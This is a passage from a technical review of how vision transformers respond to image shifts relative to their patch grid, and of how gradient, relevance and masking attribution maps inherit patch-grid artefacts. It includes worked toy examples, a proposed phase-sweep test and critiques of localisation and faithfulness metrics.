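An infinitesimal shift is much smaller than a five-pixel crop, so Gruver and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures. One counted how often the predicted class stayed the same after a shift of 10 pixels, and the other used random shifts of up to 5 pixels. Both gave similar trends. Ten is not a multiple of 16, so the first test changed the patch phase of the ViTs with 16-pixel patches. The size of the shift alone can't explain why this study disagrees with the common view.

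The link with accuracy may owe something to the way the error is computed. The outputs are class probabilities, and these hardly move when a model is confident. With two classes, if s is the difference between the scores and p the probability of the first class, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · ds/dt.

A small change in s changes the probability 24 times as much at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.99. A confident model can therefore have a small error even if its scores vary as much as those of a less confident model. Predicted labels have a similar limitation, because they change only when one class overtakes another. This weakens the conclusion that accurate models are more equivariant internally, but it affects the comparison between architectures at equal accuracy less, unless one kind is systematically more confident.

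### What training contributes

Gruver and colleagues found that, within single model families, equivariance error fell with larger models or more training data. Adding BlurPool to a ResNet-50 also reduced the error, but scale and modern training reduced it by at least as much. Some of the improvement came from training methods with no obvious connection to shifts, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Bouchacourt and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar conclusion about the importance of data from one ResNet and one ViT.

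Rojas-Gomez and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training the same Swin-T on CIFAR-10 with and without random cyclic shifts. The shifts raised its consistency from 82.7% to 94.3% and its accuracy by two points. Training alone thus closed about two thirds of the gap to full consistency, but it does not guarantee full consistency.

Results for unmodified models on small datasets differ by more than any two architectures do in the ImageNet table. Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Nano from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with a full set of augmentations and found 98.0% consistency. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained CvT-13 for 100 epochs with only horizontal flips as augmentation and found 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on CIFAR-100. Both networks contain convolutions, so adding convolutions to a transformer doesn't ensure high consistency by itself. The comparison can't isolate the effect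 of training, because the networks also differ in other ways.

Learned equivariance is also less reliable on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on two medical datasets, one of tissue samples and one of retinas. The increase was about the same for convolutional networks and ViTs. According to Ding and colleagues, Azulay and Weiss had already found that convolutional networks learn invariance only for images that resemble typical training images. Consistency measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the consistency of a chest-scan classifier, and choosing a convolutional network would not solve this problem.

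The conflicting claims are easier to reconcile once these influences are separated. A plain ViT's architecture favours equivariance less than a convolutional network's, and a ViT trained on a modest dataset with little augmentation may well be more sensitive to translation than a comparable convolutional network. Ding and colleagues trained their ViTs from scratch on ImageNet alone, and their ViT-B was less accurate and less consistent than the smaller ViT-S. Gruver and colleagues took their models from a public collection, and many of these had been trained on more data and with better methods. A comparison between the two architectures that doesn't control for accuracy can therefore favour either one.

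### Whether later layers absorb the change of phase

A trained ViT can give a stable answer in two ways. Training could make the patch embedding less sensitive to small shifts, or later layers could cancel the differences between the tokens. The Lie derivative helps to locate the error because it obeys a chain rule. For a first part h of the network followed by a second part f,

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

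where df is the matrix of derivatives of f. The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error of h after f has amplified or damped it. When Gruver and colleagues split up trained ViTs and Mixers in this way, the patch embedding made the largest single contribution to the error in the final output. Normalisation, attention and the MLPs shared the remainder fairly evenly. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. Later layers in a ViT therefore don't remove the effect of patch embedding entirely, although the split can't show how much larger it would have been without them.

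*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of the vision encoder in Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next, a model that answers questions about images. One test used gratings, regular patterns of light and dark stripes. Shifting a grating by half its period swaps the light and dark stripes. At two cycles per token, this shift is a quarter of a token's width, so it changes the patch phase. At the tested frequencies above two cycles per token, the original and shifted gratings were well separated immediately after patch embedding, but the distance between them was almost zero after the full encoder.

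This could mean that later layers absorb the phase, or that the encoder has lost the fine stripes, since two images whose differences have vanished will look alike at any phase. Two further measurements partly support the second explanation. The amplitude that survived the full encoder fell from 0.995 for a uniform pattern to 0.447 at eight cycles per token. The highest frequency at which a linear readout could still recover the pattern fell from above 16 cycles per token after patch embedding to 0.77 after the full encoder. Because some amplitude remains, the final tokens may still encode the presence of stripes without their exact position, which would be a useful form of invariance, but the test can't distinguish this from a plain loss of detail.

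Gratings are also unusually simple because they repeat across the whole image, so every token changes in the same way and no object crosses from one token into another. A second test in *ResVision* moved a fixed pattern from the centre of a token to its boundary. After patch embedding, similarity to the centred version fell sharply as the boundary cut through the pattern. The full encoder preserved more of the similarity, presumably because attention combined information from neighbouring tokens, but its output still depended on where the pattern lay relative to the grid.

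## How an attribution map should change when the image moves, and how this is measured

An attribution map can be unstable even when the label is stable, because the quantities used to compute the map can still depend on the patch phase. A short calculation shows when a gradient map must move with the image.

### When the score is exactly invariant

Let f(x) be the score of one class and T a cyclic shift, written as a permutation matrix, so that its transpose Tᵀ undoes the shift. Suppose that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x, with the chain rule on the left, gives

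Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x),

and multiplying by T gives

∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x).

The gradient map of the shifted image is the original gradient map, shifted. Input-times-gradient has the same property because T moves the pixel values and their gradients together. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

(Tx) ⊙ ∇f(Tx) = (Tx) ⊙ (T∇f(x)) = T(x ⊙ ∇f(x)).

For example, a cyclic strip of four pixels (a, b, c, d) could be scored by the sum of the products of neighbours, ab + bc + cd + da. The strip (1, 2, 0, 0) has a score of 2 and the gradient (2, 1, 2, 1). Shifted one place to the right, the strip is (0, 1, 2, 0), with the same score and the gradient (1, 2, 1, 2). Input-times-gradient also shifts one place, from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 2, 0).

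Crabbé and van der Schaar prove both results and extend them to Integrated Gradients, provided the shift leaves the baseline image unchanged. Only an image of a single colour, such as a black baseline, is unchanged by every cyclic shift. Masking one pixel at a time has the same guarantee under the same condition.

The calculation requires the score to be unchanged by a shift for every image, because the gradient at one image also depends on the scores of nearby images. For a two-pixel image (a, b), the score a² + b is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are cyclic shifts of each other. The gradients there are (2, 1) and (0, 1), but equivariance would require the second to be (1, 2). Equal scores before and after shifting an image are therefore weak evidence that its gradient map shifts with it.

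A plain ViT without positional encoding satisfies the condition for cyclic shifts by whole patches, so its gradient maps move exactly with the image under those shifts. It generally does not satisfy the condition for other shifts, which change the patch phase.

### Small changes in the score, large changes in the gradient

One might hope that a nearly invariant score would give nearly equivariant gradients. To see why it need not, write the score as f = g + h, where g is exactly invariant and h is a small deviation that oscillates along some direction u in pixel space:

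h(x) = ε sin(k u·x), with u of length 1.

Since h lies between −ε and ε, a shift changes the score by at most 2ε. But the gradient of h is εk cos(k u·x) u, and its length can reach εk. With ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the score changes by at most 0.02, while h adds a vector of length up to 10 to the gradient. Because k can be arbitrarily large, a bound on the change in the score does not bound the change in the gradient map. Integrated Gradients is less affected because adding up gradients along a path averages out much of the oscillation.

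Wróbel and colleagues illustrate the same effect within a single layer. They write the layer as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. The layer's derivative then has two parts, the matrix itself and a term for how fast the matrix changes. In their toy example, the second term greatly amplifies a small perturbation of the matrix and dominates the derivative.

Masking behaves better because it compares scores directly. Let m(x) be the image with one region covered, and let δ be the most that the shift changes the score of either the complete or the masked image. If the mask moves with the content, the shifted image with the same region covered is Tm(x), and

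|[f(Tx) − f(Tm(x))] − [f(x) − f(m(x))]| ≤ 2δ.

If covering a region lowers the score by 0.5 and δ is 0.01, covering the same region after the shift must lower the score by between 0.48 and 0.52. For a pixel whose removal lowers the score by only 0.005, the same possible change of 0.02 could reverse the sign of its entry in the map. A map of large regions can therefore be stable when a map of single pixels is not.

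The bound fails if the masks stay fixed to the patch grid while the content moves. It also requires the score to be stable for masked images, which look unlike training images. Gruver and colleagues found that learned equivariance was weaker on unfamiliar data.

### Two views of a map that changes

Wróbel and colleagues hold that a map should follow the object. They argue that vision models usually recognise the same content after a small movement, so their predictions are approximately invariant. A map should show where the evidence lies, and if the evidence has only moved, the map should move with it. For a small shift T and a map M(x), their criterion is

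M(x) ≈ T⁻¹M(Tx),

where the right-hand side is the inverse-aligned map of the shifted image.

The argument is weakest in its step from predictions to maps, because a nearly invariant score can still have a very unstable gradient. The criterion is better understood as a choice about what a map should display. Wróbel and colleagues come close to this view on grid-like patterns. They filter these patterns out as uninformative about a single prediction, but accept that the patterns contribute to the model's overall behaviour.

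On the other view, a map should change whenever the model's computation does. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) requires a saliency method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. The paper tested this by adding a constant to the input data, not by moving images. The constant had no effect on the model, but numerous methods then gave misleading attributions. The same requirement implies that a map should change when a transformation does affect the model. If a shift makes a ViT rely on a dog's ear instead of its tail, a map that still highlights the tail is wrong, even if it looks consistent.

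*COSE* (2023) turns this requirement into a metric. When a geometric transformation leaves the model's output unchanged, the map should be equivariant, and when the output changes, the map should change too. In one example, the Grad-CAM map stays similar while the classifier is right, and emphasises other areas when the classifier mistakes the transformed image for an ibis. The metric's weakness is that it detects changes in the model's behaviour only through the output. A model could base the same answer on the ear at one phase and on the tail at another, and *COSE* would then penalise a map that correctly showed the difference.

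*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) points out that making an explanation method more symmetric does not change the model, which may still use different evidence after the image is transformed. The paper instead trains the model so that its attribution maps become equivariant.

Inconsistency can still be evidence that a map is unfaithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures faithfulness by how well a map predicts the fall in the model's score when part of the input is removed. It proves that if a map is much more sensitive to small perturbations than the model is, its worst prediction error on nearby images cannot be small. The same reasoning applies to shifts. If removing a dog's ear lowers the score by 0.5 at both phases, two maps that assign the ear quite different totals cannot both predict that fall.

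Which view is right therefore depends on what the map is meant to show. If it is meant to show how the score responds to a very small change in each pixel, the gradient is correct by definition, even though it may differ between phases. Readers usually want to know which parts of the image the prediction depends on, and the effect of removing those parts is a better standard for that. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that definitions of faithfulness for attribution maps vary, but most measure how the output changes when one perturbs the features the map marks as important.

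The clinician with the re-cropped chest scan could apply this standard by covering first the spot in the lung, then the spot over the rib, in both crops. If covering the lung lowers the score equally in both, the model still relies on the lung and the second map is misleading. If covering the lung lowers the score only in the first crop and covering the rib lowers it only in the second, the model has changed its evidence and the maps are right. Ideally, the clinician would repeat the test with different fillings for the covered area.

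Papers disagree about how closely faithfulness and robustness are linked. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, although it concedes that stability may vary with how faithfulness is measured. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity as separate goals that a method has to trade off. The second account fits better for a ViT whose score changes with the patch phase, because a perfectly consistent map would have to omit something true about the model.

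### Measuring consistency for invariant models

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this dispute by starting from models that are exactly invariant, so that the model gives no reason for an attribution map to change. For a set G of transformations, they define the equivariance of a map as

Equiv(M, x) = (1/|G|) Σ cos(M(Tx), TM(x)),

where the sum covers every T in G. The cosine of two maps is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. A second metric, Inv, compares M(Tx) with M(x) itself. It suits explanations that have no position in the image, such as a list of the most influential training examples or of the concepts present.

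Their translation tests used two convolutional networks, one for heartbeat recordings and one for small pictures of clothing. They made both networks exactly invariant to translation by wrapping the edges round, using a stride of 1 in every convolution and averaging over all positions. The clothing pictures had a black border 10 pixels wide, so the clothing stayed in the frame when shifted. Other experiments covered rotations and reflections of images, and reorderings of graphs, point clouds and text, but none of the experiments used a ViT.

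Some methods gave inconsistent maps even with exactly invariant models, so the inconsistency came entirely from the method. Gradient Shap, which averages gradients over random baselines, and Feature Permutation, which replaces features with values from other inputs, repeatedly failed because their baselines do not stay fixed under the transformation. In five Gradient Shap examples chosen to show failures on the clothing pictures, the cosine similarity between the aligned maps was only 0.06 to 0.21, although the predictions were essentially unchanged.

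The experiments that relaxed invariance are more relevant to ViTs. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the final averaging in the translation networks with a layer that keeps positions separate, and trained with randomly shifted images. The predictions became almost invariant, but the equivariance of the attribution maps fell significantly. They also followed an image classifier biased towards invariance under rotations and reflections. It stayed almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of its gradients broke down, as the oscillating deviation would predict. They advise against assuming a linear relationship between the invariance of a model and the equivariance of its explanations.

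They still expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high equivariance score. This is reasonable for the effects of removing large regions, which the bound on masking covers, but it is not justified for gradients, which can change greatly and still be exact derivatives of the model's score.

An older measure of robustness is the largest change in a map under any tiny perturbation of the pixel values. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with equivariance on 1,000 heartbeat recordings. The correlations ranged from −0.23 for masking single features to −0.62 for Integrated Gradients. Maps that were more sensitive to small perturbations tended to be less equivariant, but the correlations are too weak for one measure to replace the other.

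They also propose a way to make any explanation invariant, by averaging it over all transformed copies of the input:

M_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ M(Tx).

For concept-based explanations, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that invariance rose steadily as they averaged over more transformed copies of the input, and reached 1 when they included every copy. But the formula is unsuitable for attribution maps because it does not undo each transformation before averaging. If a map places all its weight on one pixel of a four-pixel strip and shifts exactly with the image, its average over the four cyclic shifts is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which no longer shows the pixel's location. Crabbé and van der Schaar also advise reading the average as an explanation of the whole set of transformed inputs, not as a repaired version of the original explanation, and using it only when the model is invariant.

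### A phase sweep

A test for ViTs cannot assume that the model is invariant to translation, so it has to measure changes in both the score and the map. For a model with 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input, a sound procedure has six steps.

1. Take a picture larger than the input, and move a 224 by 224 window across it in steps of one pixel, from 0 to 15 pixels along each axis. This covers all 256 phases. Sixteen steps along one axis give a cheaper sample. Add a shift of exactly 16 pixels as a control.
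2. Choose the class that the model predicts at the starting position, and compute the map and the score for this class at every position. If the explained class changed with the prediction, the maps would differ for that reason alone.
3. Apply inverse alignment to every map.
4. Keep only the pixels that all the windows share. With shifts of up to 16 pixels along both axes, this leaves a square of 208 by 208 pixels, or 86% of the input.
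5. Compute the rank correlation between each aligned map and the map at the starting position.
6. Report the change in the score beside each correlation.

The 16-pixel control shift restores the original patch phase but changes the positional encodings and the content at the border. If the maps disagree after an 8-pixel shift but agree after a 16-pixel shift, the patch phase is probably responsible. If they disagree just as much after 16 pixels, something else is causing the disagreement. Cyclic shifts would make the cropping unnecessary, but the seam they create could itself receive attribution.

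Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, compares how two maps order the pixels by score. A cosine can be high simply because both maps are positive almost everywhere. For example, the maps (1, 1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1, 1) have different highest-scoring pixels, yet their cosine is 0.86, while their rank correlation is −0.33. However, rank correlation gives the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones, so it helps to also report how much the top 5% of pixels overlap.

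For the sixth step, the class score before the softmax is a better choice than the probability, which hardly changes when the model is confident. If both the map and the score change a lot, the model is responding differently and the map may correctly reflect this. If the map changes but the score does not, the cause could be an unstable gradient, a method that depends on the grid, or different evidence that happens to give the same score. Masking the same content at two phases can help distinguish these causes. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports both a rank correlation and the change in the network's output when images are shifted.

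Methods that use random noise, such as SmoothGrad, also need a comparison between two runs on the same unshifted image. These runs will differ slightly, and their agreement is the most one can expect between phases.

Claims of stability need this kind of test. Wróbel and colleagues claim that their maps are more stable, but their main results include only one rotated and shifted image, and otherwise measure localisation and the effect of deleting pixels.

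### Consistent maps that explain nothing

A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly equivariant and has a cosine of 1 at every phase, but its rank correlation is undefined because all the scores are tied. An edge detector produces a detailed map that moves exactly with the image under cyclic shifts but contains no information about the model.

A broad spot fixed at the centre of the frame also scores well, even though it ignores both the image and the model. After inverse alignment, two copies of the spot lie d pixels apart. For a Gaussian spot of standard deviation σ, and ignoring the edges of the image, the cosine between them is

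exp(−d²/4σ²).

With σ = 50 pixels and a shift of 8 pixels, this is 0.994.

Blurring raises agreement in the same way. Two maps that each mark a single pixel, 3 pixels apart, have a cosine of 0. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the cosine is 0.91, although neither map has become more accurate. A comparison between methods should therefore use the same resolution and the same added blur for all maps. Otherwise, coarseness alone will make a map appear more consistent than a detailed one.

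Useful controls for a phase sweep include the central spot, an edge detector and the map of an untrained copy of the network. If a method's map hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, the map cannot reflect what the model learned. A method should beat the central spot and pass this random-we
ights test before its consistency is treated as evidence for it.

### Localisation scores

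Most comparisons of attribution methods use other measures, which do not involve moving the image. The table defines the main ones and gives the baseline result for a uniform map.

| Measure | What it computes | Result for a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid pointing game, 2 × 2 | Share of positive attribution that falls in the cell showing the explained class | 25% |
| Energy pointing game | Share of attribution inside the object's bounding box | The box's share of the image |
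| Average precision | How well the order of the scores separates object pixels from background | The object's share of the image |
| Pixel deletion | Class probability as pixels are removed in order of their scores | The curve for a random order |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlation between the total attribution of random sets of pixels and the fall in the score when those sets are masked | Undefined, since sets of equal size have equal totals |

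The grid pointing game joins images of different classes into one grid. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses only images that the model classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell should contain little evidence for the other classes. Wróbel and colleagues instead describe the measure as whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object, so two papers can report a "grid pointing game" without measuring the same thing.

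A high score in this game need not mean that a map is faithful. Rao and colleagues give the example of a grid with two breeds of dog. Features of one dog raise the model's score for the other breed, so a map that marks both animals may be correct, yet it loses points in the game. Their alternative, DiFull, processes each cell separately with its own classifier, so no other cell can influence the result and any attribution outside the right cell must be wrong. They built DiFull for convolutional networks. In a ViT, attention connects all the cells from the first layer, so separating them would change the model more than it changes a convolutional network.

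Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the maps greatly improved localisation for some methods, including Integrated Gradients. Part of a method's advantage in such comparisons may therefore come from having smoother maps. The grid pointing game also measures only the total positive attribution in each cell, not how it is arranged there, so a map with a strong pattern in every patch could score as well as a clean map with the same totals.

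The energy pointing game score depends heavily on the size of the object. If a bounding box covers 60% of the image, a uniform map scores 60%. The score also counts attribution outside the box against the map, although networks often rely on context. If a model recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will score badly.

A control by Nishankar and colleagues gives strong evidence against localisation scores. They compared attribution methods with a fixed Gaussian spot at the centre of the frame, using images from a version of ImageNet with annotated objects. The spot had the highest average precision and the highest intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marked region and the object divided by the total area they cover. It scored well because most objects in this dataset are large and near the centre. Testing on off-centre objects would make these measures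 more informative, and any comparison on ImageNet should include the spot as a control.

An attribution method can also score well on localisation even when it has broken down. Nishankar and colleagues applied an earlier relevance method to four hierarchical transformers that its rules did not fully cover. The relevance should have summed to the class score but summed to zero, so the maps no longer explained that score. Their highest pixel still fell on the object in 80 to 93% of images, because a map can have a clear maximum whatever its total.

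*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines models trained with guidance on what their explanations should highlight. Versions selected for robustness did not automatically produce more plausible explanations. For a small convolutional network, the training often made the map's ranking of features agree less with the effect of perturbing them.

### Deletion and other tests of faithfulness

Deletion curves come closer to testing faithfulness, because they measure how the model responds to removing pixels. If the map is good, removing the most important pixels first should make the class probability fall quickly. Wróbel and colleagues remove the least important pixels first, so with a good map the probability should stay nearly constant for as long as possible. In both versions the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, and Rao and colleagues note that a removed patch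 can still influence the prediction through its shape and position.

When an image is split into 196 patches, removing 10% of the pixels can mean deleting about 20 whole patches or about 26 scattered pixels from each patch. Deleting whole patches leaves most tokens unchanged, while deleting scattered pixels changes every token. A smooth map and a finely detailed one therefore disturb the model in different ways, so the difference between their curves depends on more than how accurately they rank the pixels.

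An attribution method can also exploit a test that measures only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studied attribution maps produced by optimisation. Without constraints, these maps made DeiT-Small, a small ViT, predict the target class from an entirely black image in 99.5% of cases. The evidence for the class came from the map itself, so the map's effect on the output revealed little about the original picture. Adding constraints reduced the rate to 0.1%.

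Nishankar and colleagues concluded that Faithfulness Correlation cannot be distinguished from noise on modern architectures. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation ranged only from −0.072 to +0.085, while the scores of individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. They suggest that masking a region barely changes the output of these robust models.

This conclusion is a little too strong, because an average over many images is less noisy than the result for a single image. The full benchmark used 100 images, which would give each average a standard error of about 0.023. The highest average would then be more than three standard errors above zero, which is more than one would expect from chance even among 118 results. Some combinations probably have a real correlation, but a correlation below 0.1 is too weak to identify a good explanation of any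 particular image, so the advice not to rely on this measure still holds.

Nishankar and colleagues compare maps with Shapley values instead of bounding boxes. The Shapley value of an image segment is the average change in the score when that segment is added to a random selection of the others. These values are a better-founded reference because they come from the model's own responses, although they still depend on what fills the missing segments. The estimates used 50 images and 64 random orders per image, with a margin of error of about 0.06 on each correlation, so they can separate only methods that differ widely. Because each segment contains many pixels, agreement with Shapley values cannot show whether the details within a segment reflect the image or the patch grid.

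## How the patch grid appears in gradient and relevance maps

The fine detail in a pixel-level map of a ViT depends heavily on the last step of the backward pass, which goes from tokens to pixels through the shared embedding matrix E.

### From token gradients to pixel gradients

Let p be the column of 768 pixel values in one patch of ViT-B/16, and z the token for that patch. With patches as columns instead of rows, which transposes E, the patch embedding is

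z = Ep + b,

where b is a learned constant. Let g = ∂S/∂z be the gradient of the class score with respect to the token. A small change in pixel value pᵢ changes entry k of the token by E[k, i] times as much, so the chain rule gives

∂S/∂pᵢ = Σₖ E[k, i] gₖ, or, for the whole patch, ∂S/∂p = Eᵀg.

The rest of the network, including attention between patches, affects the pixel gradient only through g.

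Each row of E is a filter, a colour image of 16 by 16 pixels. The gradient on a patch is a weighted sum of these filters, with the entries of g as the weights, so every patch of the map is built from the same 768 filters. Sharing filters doesn't by itself make the patches look alike, because if E is invertible, the right weights can produce any image. A repeating pattern is visible only if the token gradients of different patches have their largest entries on the same few filters, or if E weights some pixel positions much more than others.

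To see the effect of uneven weights, let eᵢ be the column of E that holds all the weights for pixel position i. The gradient at that pixel is the dot product eᵢ·g, so

|∂S/∂pᵢ| ≤ ‖eᵢ‖ ‖g‖.

If the weights for the corners of a patch are small, corner pixels score low in every patch, whatever the image shows. If the entries of g are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance σ², the mean square of the gradient at position i is σ²‖eᵢ‖², which depends on the position only through the size of the weights.

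The formula also explains jumps at patch borders. Each pixel contributes to only one token, so neighbouring pixels on either side of a border get their gradients from different columns of E and different token gradients. The two pixels' gradients need not be similar, even where the image is smooth across the border.

### The contrast with overlapping kernels

The signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) with the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) shows what overlap changes. Let the score f be the sum of the squared outputs. With a stride of 1, the outputs are 4, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, and each pixel contributes to four of them. Its gradient is the sum of four terms, and the complete map is

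(8, 30, 62, 100, 100, 62, 30, 8).

The map is highest on the two bright pixels and falls off evenly on both sides. It shifts by the same amount as the signal, because a cyclic shift leaves this score unchanged.

Patch embedding keeps only the tokens 4 and 1. The score is then 4² + 1² = 17, and the token gradients are 8 and 2, twice the token values. Multiplying the weights by 8 in the first patch and by 2 in the second gives the map

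(8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8).

The two bright pixels are adjacent and equally bright, but the patch border runs between them, and their gradients are 32 and 2.

With a stride of 2, each pixel contributes to two outputs, with weights of 1 and 3 at odd places in the row and 2 and 4 at even places. The map is (8, 16, 34, 52, 32, 44, 6, 8), which still alternates, but more weakly. Convolutional networks can also have such patterns, and *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tests ways to reduce checkerboard artefacts in their gradients.

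### Two defects in one example

When the signal moves one pixel to the right, the tokens become 0 and 3, the score falls to 9, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24). Inverse alignment moves this map back by one pixel:

| | Gradient map |
|---|---|
| Original position | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Shifted by one pixel, then aligned | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 0 |

The left bright pixel's score has dropped from 32 to 6, and the right one's has risen from 2 to 12. The content is the same, but its scores depend on where the grid lies, which is phase dependence. Both maps also contain the within-patch pattern, a 1:2:3:4 ramp that restarts at each patch border and comes from the weights alone.

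Dividing out the ramp removes the pattern but not the phase dependence. The original map becomes (8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the aligned one becomes (0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 0), so they still differ. The division works here because each token is a single number. In ViT-B, the mixture of 768 filters varies from patch to patch, so there is no single ramp to divide by.

The pattern can also occur when the token gradients don't change. If the score is the sum of the two tokens, the gradient is (1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4) for every signal. After a one-pixel shift and inverse alignment, it becomes (2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1), and the ramp causes the whole difference. An uneven pattern fixed to the grid makes aligned maps disagree, though they can also disagree without one. With the original score, a shift of four pixels gives an aligned map identical to the original, including the ramp. Perfect consistency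 under shifts by whole patches is therefore no evidence that a map is free of grid patterns.

A map can change when the image shifts and still be faithful to the model. In the original position, setting the left bright pixel to zero lowers the score by 16, and setting the right one to zero lowers it by 1. After the shift, the score falls by 5 and 8 respectively. This small model relies mainly on the left pixel before the shift and on the right pixel after it, so a map with the same scores in both positions would be consistent but unfaithful. The ramp also correctly describes the effect of small changes, since slightly brightening the fourth pixel raises the score four times as fast as brightening the first by the same amount.

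In a real ViT, the final tokens may hardly change with the phase, as in the grating test in *ResVision*. But the pixel map can still change, because the earlier layers receive different inputs and the backward pass depends on their activations.

Averaging the absolute scores at each of the 256 positions in a patch, over all patches of many photographs, could measure the within-patch pattern separately. In the example, the average over the two patches is (5, 10, 15, 20) before the shift and (3, 6, 9, 12) after it. Both averages rise in the same proportions, although the maps disagree. The content of ordinary photographs has no fixed relation to the grid, so a method without a within-patch pattern should give nearly equal averages at all positions.

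A clear peak or ramp in the gradient profile means that the class score is not exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, though the deviation may be too small to affect predictions. If the score were exactly invariant, its gradient map would move with the image, and averaging over images at every phase would give a flat profile.

Jumps at patch borders need a separate measure. One option is to compare the average difference between neighbouring pixels across patch borders with the average difference inside patches. In the example's original map, the difference is 30 across the border and averages 5 inside the patches.

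### How other methods inherit both defects

The more elaborate methods change the token gradient or multiply the result by the pixel values, but they still apply Eᵀ. The table gives their results for the example, where the score is the sum of squared tokens and Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline.

| Method | Original position | Shifted by one pixel, then aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0, 0, 0, 32, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 0, 0, 0 |
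| SmoothGrad, average over all noise | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0, 0, 0, 16, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Basic LRP | 0, 0, 0, 16, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 6, 0, 0, 0 |

Input-times-gradient computes p ⊙ Eᵀg. Multiplying by the pixel values hides the ramp wherever the pixels are zero, but the two bright pixels still have very different scores, and the shift reverses which one scores higher.

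In SmoothGrad, E is the same for all n noisy copies, so it comes outside the average:

(1/n) Σ Eᵀg(x + εᵢ) = Eᵀ [(1/n) Σ g(x + εᵢ)].

The noise therefore changes only the token gradients, and any unevenness in the weights of E remains. In the example, the token gradient is proportional to the token, so zero-mean noise cancels out and the expected map is the ordinary gradient. The phase dependence also remains, because every noisy copy has its patch borders in the same place.

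Noise averaging can still reduce the phase dependence caused by rapid oscillations, which make the gradient unstable while barely changing the score. Averaging a wave sin(k u·x) over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). For k = 1,000 and σ = 0.003, this factor is about 0.01, so a gradient contribution of length 10 would shrink to about 0.1. The factor is closer to 1 for smaller k, so slower differences between phases remain.

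Averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image may make the grid easier to see. If the speckle varies independently between copies, averaging 50 maps reduces it by a factor of about 7 but leaves a pattern that is the same in every map unchanged.

Integrated Gradients averages over images between a baseline patch p′ and the real patch p, again on a fixed grid:

(p − p′) ⊙ Eᵀ ∫₀¹ g(α) dα,

where g(α) is the token gradient at a fraction α of the way from the baseline. Its scores in the example add up to 17 before the shift and 9 after it, which is exactly the score in each case. The method's guarantee about the total thus holds at both phases, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided between the two bright pixels.

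The basic rule of LRP divides the relevance Rₖ of each token entry among the pixels in proportion to their contributions, E[k, i]pᵢ. Ignoring the constant b, the relevance of pixel i is

Rᵢ = pᵢ Σₖ E[k, i] cₖ, with cₖ = Rₖ/zₖ.

This is p ⊙ Eᵀc, the formula for input-times-gradient with c in place of g. AttnLRP's rules for softmax apply to the layers above the patch embedding, so they can improve c but do not change this last step. Some versions of LRP use a modified rule for the patch embedding, which can weaken the pattern, but that rule also starts from the same E in every patch.

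### What published maps show

Signs of the grid appeared in work on adversarial attacks before they became a topic in attribution. These attacks use gradients to make a barely visible change to an image that causes the model to fail. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) computed such changes for two ViTs and two ResNets, altering each pixel by at most one grey level. The patterns for the ViTs clearly lined up with the patch borders, while those for the ResNets showed no such order. Each step of the standard attack they used depends only on the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size, so small weights at the edges of a patch would not by themselves explain the alignment. Shared filters or jumps between patches probably contributed.

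Another early study, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), illustrates phase dependence. A pattern made for one patch of a DeiT, a widely used ViT, lost its effect when shifted by a single pixel but kept it when shifted to line up with another patch. Which pixel changes were effective therefore depended much more on position within a patch than on which patch was changed.

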